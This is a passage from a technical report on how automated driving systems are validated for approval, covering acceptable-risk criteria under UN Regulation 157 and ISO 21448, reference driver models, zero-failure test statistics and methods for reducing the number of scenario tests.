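Suppose three manufacturers find that their software recognises a dark-clothed pedestrian at dusk only from 12 metres away. One adds a thermal camera and tests whether the vehicle can now stop in time from 40 km/h. Another limits the vehicle to 30 km/h in poor light, a speed from which it can stop in 10 metres, and tests whether it does so and whether the limit takes effect in time. The third excludes dusk from the ODD and tests whether the vehicle ends its trip safely before the light fades. All three may have met the duty to control the hazard, but none could use another's tests.

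Manufacturers can also differ in how they rate a hazard and in how much remaining risk they accept. Other differences come from oversights. A manufacturer that never considered dark clothing will have no tests for it and therefore no failures. Its test report may look better than the other three, so an assessor has to examine the hazard analysis as well as the results.

Koopman and colleagues propose reducing this dependence on each manufacturer's imagination by having developers share scenarios with the certification authority. The authority would decide which ones to include in a common catalogue for each ODD, and independent test houses would run every ADS against that catalogue in simulation. Developers could keep the scenarios they contribute private. A competitor that failed one would receive only general feedback, such as that its system had failed in an interaction with a cyclist.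 It could not tune the software to that particular test, so it would have to improve how the system handles cyclists in general.

The proposal draws on mobile phone certification, where an industry body adds test cases as standards develop and failures occur in use. Before a test is added, two separate organisations must normally show that they can run it, which guards against tests that only their inventor can reproduce. For third-generation phones, the compulsory programme grew from tens of test cases to thousands within several quarters. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that phones are much simpler and that secret scenarios could be unfair. A manufacturer might fail because of a highly unlikely event without learning what it was, so the authority would also have to judge how probable each scenario is in the ODD.

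## Turning "no unreasonable risk" into measurable criteria

A hazard analysis identifies what can go wrong, such as a vehicle recognising a pedestrian too late at dusk, but it does not determine how rare such failures must be before an authority should approve the vehicle. The regulations set that limit only in general phrases, above all "free of unreasonable risk", which someone has to turn into numbers.

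### What makes a risk unreasonable

In engineering standards, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe system may still carry some risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines how UN, EU, German and British rules use these words, and finds that none of them defines risk itself. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation do define "unreasonable" risk, as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

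The definition does not specify which roads to use for the comparison. The EU rules tie it to the ODD, but Regulation No. 157 does not. By the German figures in the first section, a motorway ADS with one fatal accident every 400 million kilometres would look safer than human drivers on all roads (one every 210 million) but more dangerous than human drivers on motorways (one every 662 million).

"No unreasonable risk" also leaves open which harms count. Nolte and colleagues read the EU rules as concerned mainly with injury and death, whereas the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also mentions traffic offences and inconvenience to the public. A robotaxi that blocks a junction every day without hurting anyone could meet a criterion based only on crashes.

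German rules contain several different safety standards. The authority must revoke a permit if a danger to life "cannot be ruled out", and no number of tests could rule one out. Another clause accepts the general risk of local traffic, and a third requires test cases to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. An ADS exactly as safe as human drivers would satisfy only the clause on local traffic.

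A survey of safety standards, cited in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". These concepts cannot be measured, so a regulator or manufacturer has to choose a measurable criterion on society's behalf.

### Choosing a yardstick

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes several criteria for acceptable risk mentioned in ISO 21448. Under a positive risk balance, a system must prevent more harm than it causes, so an ADS must cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces. Under the GAMAB principle, named for its French abbreviation, a new system must be at least as good as comparable existing ones. Manufacturers may also argue that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable,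 or compare the remaining risk with people's natural risk of death.

The competent and careful driver is a stricter yardstick than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose that such drivers cause 40% of fatal accidents on German motorways but account for very little of the distance. The others would then cover about 1.1 billion kilometres between fatal accidents. Suppose also that an ADS already on the market has one every 1.5 billion kilometres. The table applies these figures to a new ADS that has one every 800 million:

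| Yardstick | Distance between fatal accidents | New ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Better than human drivers overall | 662 million km | Pass |
| Equal to a competent and careful driver | 1.1 billion km (assumed) | Fail |
| No worse than the existing ADS | 1.5 billion km (assumed) | Fail |

Only the first figure comes from accident statistics. Police reports do not divide the distance driven between careful and careless drivers, so any rate for careful drivers is an estimate. GAMAB needs an existing system with a known rate, which the first ADS of its kind does not have.

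Any overall rate can also improve while the risk to some road users rises. An ADS could halve deaths among car occupants but kill more motorcyclists, and still achieve a positive balance. ISO 21448 guards against this by also requiring that there be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users (quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023).

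The draft Global Technical Regulation of January 2026 required that an ADS pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). In May the United Kingdom proposed an explanation of the second requirement for the parallel UN Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies that level of driving, taking national differences into account. It could compare the ADS with a reference driver or use a behaviour-based approach. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same clause with different criteria.

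### When a collision is foreseeable

To apply the rule in Regulation No. 157 on foreseeable and preventable collisions, an engineer can quantify how foreseeable a situation is by its exposure, which is how often it occurs in the ODD. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) assigns an exposure to each functional scenario and a probability to each concrete scenario within it. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of the concrete scenario.

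Suppose a vehicle on the motorway meets one cut-in per hour, and one cut-in in a million is extremely close and fast. A single car would meet such a cut-in once in a million hours, which is far longer than its service life. But a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 300 hours a year would meet about 30 of them annually, so the manufacturer could hardly call them unforeseeable. The same fleet would meet an event with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ per hour about once in 33 years. A manufacturer might propose that frequency as the threshold for foreseeability, but Regulation No. 157 doesn't set one, so the manufacturer would need the authority's agreement.

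The engineer must apply the threshold to a range of events. Cut-ins at a gap between 24 and 26 metres are more common than those between 24.9 and 25.1 metres, and if the ranges are narrow enough, every cut-in becomes too rare to consider. It is safer to measure how often drivers meet a cut-in at least as severe as a given one, for example one with less than one second to collision.

Recorded traffic seldom contains enough events near the threshold, so analysts have to extrapolate from milder ones. The ADS may also change how often these events occur. If a cautious ADS leaves longer gaps than the human drivers in the recordings did, more drivers cut in ahead of it.

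### When a collision is preventable

Regulation No. 157 distinguishes preventable from unpreventable scenarios by simulating a competent and careful driver. Its third annex describes two models of this driver, which manufacturers and authorities can use as guidance. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

In performance model 1, the driver ignores another car's sideways movement until that car's centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). The driver brakes only if the time to collision is less than two seconds.

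In the earlier cut-in at 90 and 54 km/h, the gap closes at 10 metres per second, and the other car, moving sideways at 1 metre per second, reaches the reference line for lane intrusion after 1.15 seconds. The model driver starts to brake after

0.375 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.525 seconds

or about 0.38 seconds after lane intrusion. The gap shrinks by 3.8 metres in that time, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres under full braking. The driver therefore prevents the collision if the gap at lane intrusion is at least 13.2 metres.

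The result depends strongly on how fast the other car moves sideways. The gaps in the table are those at lane intrusion if the vehicle behind has not yet slowed down:

| Sideways speed | Model driver starts to brake | Smallest gap without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 s before lane intrusion | 5.5 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.38 s after lane intrusion | 13.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.63 s after lane intrusion | 15.8 m |

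The regulation's separate cut-in rule gives 11.8 metres in all three cases. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, the rule requires the ADS to avoid some collisions that the model driver could not. According to the annex, an ADS may prevent some collisions that people cannot. At 0.5 metres per second, however, the model driver can prevent some collisions that the rule does not require the ADS to avoid. Tests based only on the cut-in rule would miss these collisions, although the general duty to avoid preventable collisions still applies.

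Performance model 2 represents a driver who anticipates danger and has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. This driver brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. Precautionary braking depends on the distance needed to stop if the car ahead suddenly brakes at 7 m/s². In the example, the driver may therefore respond at gaps of up to about 85 metres, whereas the model 1 driver waits until the gap is below 20 metres. If the other car is 70 metres ahead and drifts towards the lane at only 0.25 m/s, the model 2 driver already brakes at about 2 m/s².

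### How careful the model drivers are

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes, recorded in an American study of more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads. In each event, another car cut in and the driver avoided a collision by braking. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

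| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the human driver | Later in 27 events | Earlier in 28 events |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

Model 1's three collisions happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. Its delay is fixed at 1.15 seconds, whereas people probably react faster when the danger is greater. Model 2 braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

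These differences could change whether a collision counts as preventable. Suppose a car moves sideways at 2 metres per second and the gap at lane intrusion is 15 metres. This cut-in is too fast for the regulation's cut-in rule to apply. Model 1 requires a gap of 17.1 metres to avoid a collision, so the collision counts as unpreventable and the ADS is allowed to have it, even if an alert person would have braked in time. Model 2 can cause the opposite error. If the other car drifts a little before swerving, the simulated car may already have slowed down, so the collision counts as preventable although a careful person would have had no reason to brake so early.

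The sample excludes drivers who steered to avoid the collision. It also contains no human collisions, because the researchers selected near-crashes, but this probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events in the original selection were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average. If they are right, a competent and careful model should brake earlier than these drivers, which makes the delay in model 1 harder to justify. The 38 events show that model 1 does not always represent a competent driver, though they are too few to establish the right reaction time.

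### Criteria for one test and for many

A driver model is used to judge each scenario separately. Myers and Saigol see two disadvantages in requiring an ADS to match a reference driver in every scenario. The regulator would have to develop and verify the reference driver, and developers might have to copy its decisions even if driving differently would cause fewer crashes overall.

One proposal combines two kinds of rule. An ADS fails if it breaks a prescriptive rule in even one test. Risk-based rules cover outcomes that are undesirable but sometimes acceptable, such as leaving too small a margin on one side to avoid a collision on the other. For these rules, each test receives a severity score, and whether the ADS passes depends on how often each severity level occurs over many tests.

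| What the ADS should do | How testers judge it |
|---|---|
| Avoid every collision while other road users behave reasonably | One violation is a fail |
| Obey traffic rules while other road users behave reasonably | One violation is a fail |
| Limit the harm when others behave unreasonably | Severity and frequency over many tests |
| Leave reasonable safety margins | Severity and frequency over many tests |
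| Show consideration for other road users | Severity and frequency over many tests |

An ADS vehicle that brushes a properly parked car once in 10,000 runs has failed. If it passes parked cars too closely in 40 of those runs, testers need to know what share is acceptable. The regulator decides whether to set a fixed rule or a limit on how often violations may occur. Regulation No. 157, for instance, makes the minimum following distance a fixed rule with exceptions, although it is a safety margin, like the gap to a parked car.

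The acceptable share follows from a simple division:

acceptable share of runs = λ / e

where λ is the tolerable rate of an outcome per hour and e is how often the functional scenario occurs per hour. If λ is 10⁻⁷ and the scenario occurs once in 100 hours, the outcome may occur in one run in 100,000. If the scenario occurs ten times an hour, it may occur in only one run in 100 million. The concrete scenarios must also appear in the tests in the same proportions as on the road. A tester who runs mostly difficult ones will overestimate the rate unless the calculation corrects for that.

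Myers and Saigol apply the tolerable rate to each functional scenario separately, which is common in risk assessment but allows the total rate to grow with the number of scenarios. If 50 scenarios each reach a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the combined rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is about 30 times the rate of fatal crashes in the UK, which they estimate at 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. A regulator who wants to limit the total rate must divide that limit among the scenarios.

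### What a run of passes proves

When a limit concerns a rate, the tester needs to know how many runs without a failure are enough. The formula for failure-free test miles from the first section also works for runs:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the failure probability at the limit and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is no better than that. For α = 0.05 and p = 0.001, n is 2,995. About 3,000 failure-free runs therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs is three divided by the limit.

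The formula assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions the claim covers. Repeating one cut-in 3,000 times in a simulator that always gives the same result provides no more information than running it once. If all 3,000 runs take place in dry daylight, they cannot support a claim about rain at night. Coverage of the parameter ranges therefore matters as much as the number of runs.

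A tester can allow for failures by planning a longer test, with about 4,700 runs for one failure or about 6,300 for two. The tester has to decide this in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a test after a failure increases the chance of passing an unsafe system. If a tester plans for no failures, sees one in the first 3,000 runs and then continues to 4,700, that chance rises from 5% to almost 8%.

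A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. An ADS with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must fail no more than about once in 28,000 runs. A manufacturer therefore needs either a system far better than the limit or a longer test that permits some failures.

A wide range of test results can be inconclusive. Myers and Saigol give the example of a common scenario with a limit of one severe crash in 10 million runs, simulated 10 million times. A result of no crashes does not demonstrate that the vehicle meets the limit, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of the same result. Even three crashes do not prove that it exceeds the limit, since a vehicle at the limit has an 8% chance of three or more. The verdict depends on who bears the burden of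 proof. The vehicle fails with no crashes if the manufacturer must prove safety, and passes with three if the authority must prove danger.

### Dividing an accepted rate of harm

Limits on deaths and serious injuries are so low that testers can hardly ever show directly that a vehicle meets them. They can instead count hazardous behaviours, which are more frequent and sometimes lead to harm. In phantom braking, for example, the vehicle brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. This usually causes no harm, but a car behind may fail to stop in time.

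Suppose a manufacturer and the authority accept one serious injury from phantom braking per 100 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. For driving time, the zero-failure formula becomes

T = −ln(α) / A

where A is the accepted rate. At 95% confidence this gives about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a hundred cars driving nonstop. Applying that requirement to every phantom braking would be the most cautious choice, because it treats each one as if it injured somebody.

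Betschinske and colleagues describe a less demanding method from ISO 21448, which divides the accepted rate of harm by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm:

accepted rate of the behaviour = A / (P(E) × P(C) × P(S))

P(E) is the probability that the circumstances make harm possible, for instance when another car is following closely. P(C) is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S) is the probability that the resulting collision causes a serious injury. If each of them is 0.1, one phantom braking in a thousand causes a serious injury. The manufacturer may then accept 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ phantom brakings per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3 × 10⁵ hours without a phantom braking, which a hundred cars could drive in just over four months.

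Acceptance criteria can also limit the probability of a hazardous behaviour under given conditions, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes. If phantom braking occurs only under metal sign gantries and the vehicle passes one gantry per hour, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour becomes 10⁻⁵ per gantry. Testers can then demonstrate that the vehicle meets the limit with 300,000 gantry passes, without driving the road between gantries. Engineers can also divide a limit between functions of the ADS, such as perception and planning.

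ISO 21448 does not require manufacturers to do any of this. Putze and colleagues found that the standard permits purely qualitative criteria, that its initial risk evaluation distinguishes only between zero and nonzero severity and controllability, and that it never defines "hazardous behaviour". The definition affects the calculation because a team that counts only unnecessary braking above 5 m/s² will record fewer events than one that counts all unnecessary braking. The limit of 10⁻⁵ is valid only if the 10⁻³ refers to the same events.

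### If the probability of harm is wrong

The test drives count phantom brakings and cannot reveal an error in the assumed probability of harm. The table shows what happens if a vehicle just meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ phantom brakings per hour but the probability of harm differs from the assumed value:

| True probability of harm | Serious injuries per hour | Failure-free hours that were really needed |
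|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 10⁻³ (as assumed) | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ |

If the true value is 10⁻², the vehicle can pass the test and cause ten times the accepted harm.

A manufacturer can get the probability of harm wrong by taking it from other vehicles. The example in ISO 21448 assumes the values are known from field data, but Putze and colleagues object that these values can depend on the ADS, including its ODD and its choice of routes. Suppose another car follows closely in 10% of ordinary driving, but the new ADS works only in traffic jams, where another car follows closely 50% of the time. The probability of harm rises to 5 × 10⁻³, and the manufacturer may accept only 2 × 10⁻⁶ phantom brakings per hour. The failure-free test then has to last 1.5 million hours instead of 300,000. A software update that makes phantom braking last longer could change the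 probability again, even if the number of events stays the same.

The factors may also depend on each other. Suppose the driver behind fails to stop in time in 5% of cases on dry roads and 30% on wet ones, and roads are wet for a fifth of the driving time. The average is 10%, as assumed. But if spray from other vehicles causes all the phantom braking, every case happens on a wet road, and the correct figure is 30%. Putze and colleagues therefore make each probability conditional on all earlier events in the chain.

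Their other correction concerns harm with several causes. Phantom braking, a badly timed lane change and an unnecessary stop may all cause rear-end injuries. Their contributions add up, so the manufacturer cannot allow each behaviour the full 10⁻⁸. If ten behaviours share the limit equally and each has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, each may occur at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Testers can look for all ten during the same drives, but those drives must now total 3 million hours. The sum may overstate the risk by counting some events twice, but it omits any behaviour that nobody has identified.

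Measuring the probability of harm through ordinary driving would take as long as the direct test. By the zero-failure formula, about 3,000 phantom brakings without a serious injury would show that the probability is below 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ phantom brakings per hour, the vehicle would need 3 × 10⁸ hours to produce that many. The manufacturer therefore saves test time only if the evidence comes from another source, such as simulation, track tests with deliberately triggered braking, or data from comparable vehicles.

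Splitting the probability into factors makes this easier, because 29 events without the outcome are enough to show that a factor is below 0.1. But each estimate has its own 5% risk of error, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the division ignores these uncertainties. If each of the three factors is estimated with 95% confidence, the manufacturer can count on only 85% confidence in the three together, before adding the uncertainty of the road test.

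Data from vehicles in service can correct some of the assumptions later. At the accepted rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 300 hours a year would produce about 30 phantom brakings a year, so collecting 3,000 would take a century. But if another car was following closely in 15 of the first 30, the manufacturer would know within a year that its assumption of 10% was wrong.

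## How many tests are needed, and how the number is cut

After a manufacturer and an authority agree on what counts as a pass, testers still have to choose which concrete scenarios to run. Even one logical scenario can contain more than a test track could handle in a year, so most have to be left out. Each method of reducing the number relies on an assumption about the ADS or traffic, and an assessor who rejects that assumption can also reject the shorter list of tests.

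### Counting the combinations

If a tester considers v₁ values of one parameter, v₂ of another and so on for k parameters, the number of concrete scenarios is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

For example, a tester might describe a cut-in with six parameters:

| Parameter | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ADS vehicle | 54 to 130 km/h in steps of 4 | 20 |
| Gap | 5 to 50 metres in steps of 5 | 10 |
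| Closing speed | 4 to 40 km/h in steps of 4 | 10 |
| Sideways speed | 0.4 to 2 m/s in steps of 0.4 | 5 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Other vehicle | Car, lorry, motorcycle | 3 |

The product is 120,000 runs. A simulator would finish them in two weeks at ten seconds per run, while a track team that needs five minutes per run would take more than a year, working day and night. Each additional parameter multiplies the total, so adding ten positions of the sun would raise it to 1.2 million.

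### Covering pairs and triples

Many failures depend on only a few parameters. An ADS that brakes late for motorcycles in fog may do so at most speeds and gaps, so a few tests with a motorcycle in fog could reveal the problem. Testers therefore often aim for t-wise coverage, in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test.

Three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

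| Test | Road | Light | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Lorry |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Lorry |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Car |

These tests should reveal any failure triggered by only two of the conditions, such as a wet road and darkness. They will miss a failure that also requires a lorry, because no test combines all three.

If the parameters are sorted from the most values to the fewest, full t-wise coverage needs at least

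n = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₜ

tests. Each test contains only one combination of values of those t parameters, so any shorter list would leave some combinations out. For the cut-in, the minimum grows quickly with t:

| Combinations covered | Calculation | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 20 × 10 | 200 |
| Triples | 20 × 10 × 10 | 2,000 |
| Any four parameters | 20 × 10 × 10 × 5 | 10,000 |
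| Any five parameters | 20 × 10 × 10 × 5 × 4 | 40,000 |
| All six parameters | 20 × 10 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 | 120,000 |

Only the parameters with the most values affect the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of values. If the tester stopped varying the type of vehicle, the full set would shrink to 40,000 tests, but covering every pair would still take 200. Halving the number of speeds would halve both figures.

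Software can build a covering array, which is a short list of scenarios with the required coverage. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that builds the list step by step. If the first scenario is driving straight ahead on a straight road in sunshine, the tool may next choose a U-turn at a T-junction in rain, because that adds three new pairs (rain with U-turn, rain with T-junction, and U-turn with T-junction). It can also avoid combinations the tester has ruled out. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), the tool found many failures in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

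### How many conditions a failure needs

The choice of t determines which failures the tests can miss. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that testers can choose t to fit their budget, but an assessor would want a better justification.

The usual reason comes from other kinds of software. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed error reports from several fields and found no failure that needed more than six conditions to trigger it. If the same held for an ADS, six-wise coverage would be enough. This would not reduce the number of tests for the cut-in above, which has only six parameters, but it could reduce it greatly for a more detailed description. Ten additional parameters with three values each would raise the number of combinations to 7.1 billion, while the minimum number of tests for six-wise coverage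 would stay at 120,000.

Nobody has comparable failure data for ADS, but there are reasons to expect failures that depend on more conditions. For example, an ADS might overlook a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the wet road reflects it, the lens is scratched, the road bends, a white lorry stands in the background, and the pedestrian wears a pale coat and pushes a pram. That is seven conditions, not counting speed and distance. A failure may also depend on what happened several seconds earlier.

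A covering array also leaves the same gaps between tested values as a full grid. The 2018 paper therefore combines covering arrays for discrete parameters with a search for failures over continuous ones. Testers commonly add random tests in case a fault appears only when more than t conditions combine.

### Dropping scenarios outside the ODD

An ADS that never drives in snow does not need to be tested on cut-ins in snow. If its ODD excludes snow and fog, the 120,000 combinations fall to 60,000. If it also excludes speeds above 90 km/h, 30,000 combinations remain, and the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of values falls to 100.

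This reduction assumes that the vehicle stays inside its ODD. Snow can start to fall during a journey, so the manufacturer still needs some tests of how the ADS ends the trip.

It can also be hard to judge whether a scenario is relevant to an ODD. *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* (O'Malley, 2023), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, gives each scenario a relevance between 0 and 1. The tester includes every scenario above a chosen threshold. A scenario below the threshold may still be included, with a probability equal to its relevance divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a scenario with a relevance of 0.2 has a 40% chance. This random selection keeps some apparently unimportant scenarios in the tests and prevents the developer from knowing the list in advance. O'Malley tried the filter on an existing scenario database but did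 not test a vehicle with the selected scenarios.

### Coarser steps

Testers can also use fewer values for each parameter. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites a method by Schuldt and colleagues that divides continuous parameters into equivalence classes, which are ranges within which the tester expects the ADS to behave the same way. One value can then represent the whole class.

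Tests that are poorly placed around a boundary can miss a failure. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, the cut-in rule in Regulation No. 157 requires the ADS to avoid a collision if the gap is above 11.8 metres. An ADS that takes 0.6 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 14.3 metres, so it breaks the rule at every gap between 11.8 and 14.3 metres. A tester who varies the gap in steps of 5 metres will test at 10 and 15 metres and find no violation, because the rule does not require the ADS to avoid the collision at 10 metres and the ADS does avoid it at 15.

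One more test at 12 metres, just above the threshold, would reveal the problem, and the tester could keep the coarser steps elsewhere. For perception, however, testers may not know in advance which angle of the sun or colour of clothing will change the result.

### Sampling common or critical scenarios

Instead of using a regular grid, testers can draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. The share of failures then estimates the failure rate on the road, provided the recorded traffic resembles the traffic the ADS will meet. However, most of the tests will be easy. If one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous in a particular way, a random sample of 1,000 cut-ins has a 90% chance of containing none like it.

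Sampling by criticality concentrates on situations that are likely to cause harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to find them. It distinguishes conditions that trigger an error in the ADS, such as glare, from traffic situations in which an error is dangerous, such as a short distance to the vehicle ahead. If glare hides that vehicle in a single camera image, the object-tracking software will probably keep track of it. A longer error may still do no harm if the vehicle is far away. A tester who searches only for short distances may therefore never test the combination of glare and short distance that leads to a collision.

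Testers who choose critical scenarios more often than they occur in traffic have to correct for this when they estimate a failure rate. In importance sampling, they weight each result by the scenario's probability in traffic divided by its probability in the tests. If very close cut-ins are 100 times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in such a cut-in counts as a hundredth of a failure. An error in the assumed road frequency carries over directly into the estimated failure rate.

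Some methods combine several ways of cutting the number of tests. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one that starts with a covering array of parameter intervals and draws values from each interval, often according to how frequently they occur in traffic. It then groups similar hazardous scenarios and tests only the centre of each group. This removes near-duplicates, but the centre may be milder than the worst scenarios in the group. If a group contains gaps from 6 to 12 metres, a test at 9 metres does not show what happens at 6 metres.

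Critical tests can also be so hard that failing them is not evidence of a defect. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) object in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many methods create situations no vehicle could handle, for example by making another car swerve across the road at the last moment.

Other tests are so easy that an ADS can pass without reacting. Li and colleagues give the example of a vehicle merging onto a main road while another approaches at the same speed. If a collision is possible only within 5 metres of the merge point, the two vehicles collide only if their distances from that point differ by at most 10 metres. Suppose the ADS vehicle starts 50 metres away and the tester chooses the other vehicle's distance at random between 0 and 100 metres. In 80% of the tests, the ADS vehicle could ignore the other vehicle and keep its speed without a collision. Removing those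 tests would lose almost no evidence of how it handles a conflict.

### Removing tests of the same requirement

Large projects accumulate tests that check nearly the same thing. An obvious way to cut the number is to keep one test for each requirement, so that every requirement is still covered.

Pan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases*, measured what is lost when tests are removed. They started with 736 tests of an automotive system, covering 54 requirements. Each test created a fault condition and checked whether the system reported and later cleared the right diagnostic code. The complete set had revealed 220 different faults, and on average about 12 tests detected each one.

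The researchers' method compares the wording of the tests and searches for a set that is as varied as possible while keeping at least one test for every requirement. They compared it with a random choice under the same condition:

| Tests kept | Requirements covered | Faults found by random choice | Faults found by choosing varied tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (54 tests) | 100% | 25.9% | 26.3% |
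| 40% (294 tests) | 100% | 65.5% | 78.7% |
| 90% (662 tests) | 100% | 96.4% | 98.6% |

With one test per requirement, nearly three quarters of the faults went undetected. Choosing varied tests helped most for mid-sized test sets, and half of the original tests found 86% of the faults. Covering every requirement still helped somewhat, because 54 tests chosen at random without that condition found only 19.9% of the faults.

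The percentages may be different for an ADS, since diagnostic functions are much simpler than driving. One test per requirement would probably be even less adequate for driving, where a requirement such as avoiding preventable collisions applies to thousands of situations. Comparing the wording of tests may also work less well. The best version of the method gave extra weight to rare words and numbers, which distinguished tests built from the same template. It would distinguish a gap of 11 metres from one of 12 metres, but would not account for the threshold in the cut-in rule that lies between them.

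### Letting extreme cases stand for many

Testing an ADS under the most demanding conditions would make many easier driving tests unnecessary, but only if the ADS behaves consistently, so that passing a harder test means it would also pass the easier ones. Engineers use the same reasoning when they test a bridge with the heaviest permitted lorry and do not repeat the test with lighter ones.

Suppose an ADS vehicle is 10 metres from the point where its path crosses another road, travelling at 5 m/s. A car on the other road approaches at the speed limit of 50 km/h, and a stationary car blocks the ADS vehicle's path beyond the crossing. If the ADS vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the crossing after 1.5 seconds at 8.1 m/s. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 5.4 metres. Ignoring vehicle lengths, the ADS vehicle can safely go first only if the approaching car is at least 21 metres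 from the crossing and the stationary car is at least 5.4 metres beyond it.

This is the most critical case in which going first is safe. An ADS that handles it should also handle every case in which both distances are larger, a property that Li and colleagues call rationality. One test, or in practice a few near the limit, could then replace all the easier tests from the same starting position and speed.

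A second property, determinacy, would reduce the number of starting positions and speeds to test. A vehicle that brakes to a stop from 108 km/h passes through 99 km/h. If the vehicle is determinate, it will brake the same way when it starts from that point at 99 km/h, so the tester does not need to test that start separately.

Li and colleagues examined eight open driving systems, and most lacked these properties. Five of them sometimes handled a difficult case safely but failed in an easier one. This happened to Apollo in 3.9% of lane-change tests. The other four were end-to-end systems, which use machine learning to turn sensor data into driving decisions, and their rates were 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected types of scenario. One of them, LMDrive, merged successfully ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. With a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both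 to pass, although the second car should have made no difference.

None of the eight systems accelerated consistently, and seven braked inconsistently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 99 km/h than when it had already slowed to that speed from 108 km/h. A test in which it stops in time from 108 km/h therefore does not show that it could also stop in time if it started braking at one of the lower speeds it passes through.

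A commercial ADS may be more consistent than these systems, but its manufacturer would have to show this before skipping the easier tests. To show with 95% confidence that the ADS fails fewer than 1% of easier cases, the manufacturer would need about 300 randomly chosen cases with no failures, by the zero-failure formula in the previous section. Li and colleagues recommend that developers design for both properties from the start. Doing so simplifies approval but may limit how developers can use machine learning.

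### Which parameters describe a scenario

All of these methods assume that the chosen parameters include everything important. The usual parameters of a cut-in include the vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and the sideways speed, but a real driver may also brake while changing lanes. A tester who assumes constant speed will not see how the ADS responds to this braking.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) investigated how much such simplifications matter for the scenarios in Regulation No. 157. The study used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. For each recorded event, it simulated how four driver models would respond to the other vehicle's actual movements, and then to a simplified version described by a few parameters. Each event was repeated with ten different initial distances, which gave 3,620 simulations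 of cut-ins, 8,190 of cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and 4,820 of a braking car ahead.

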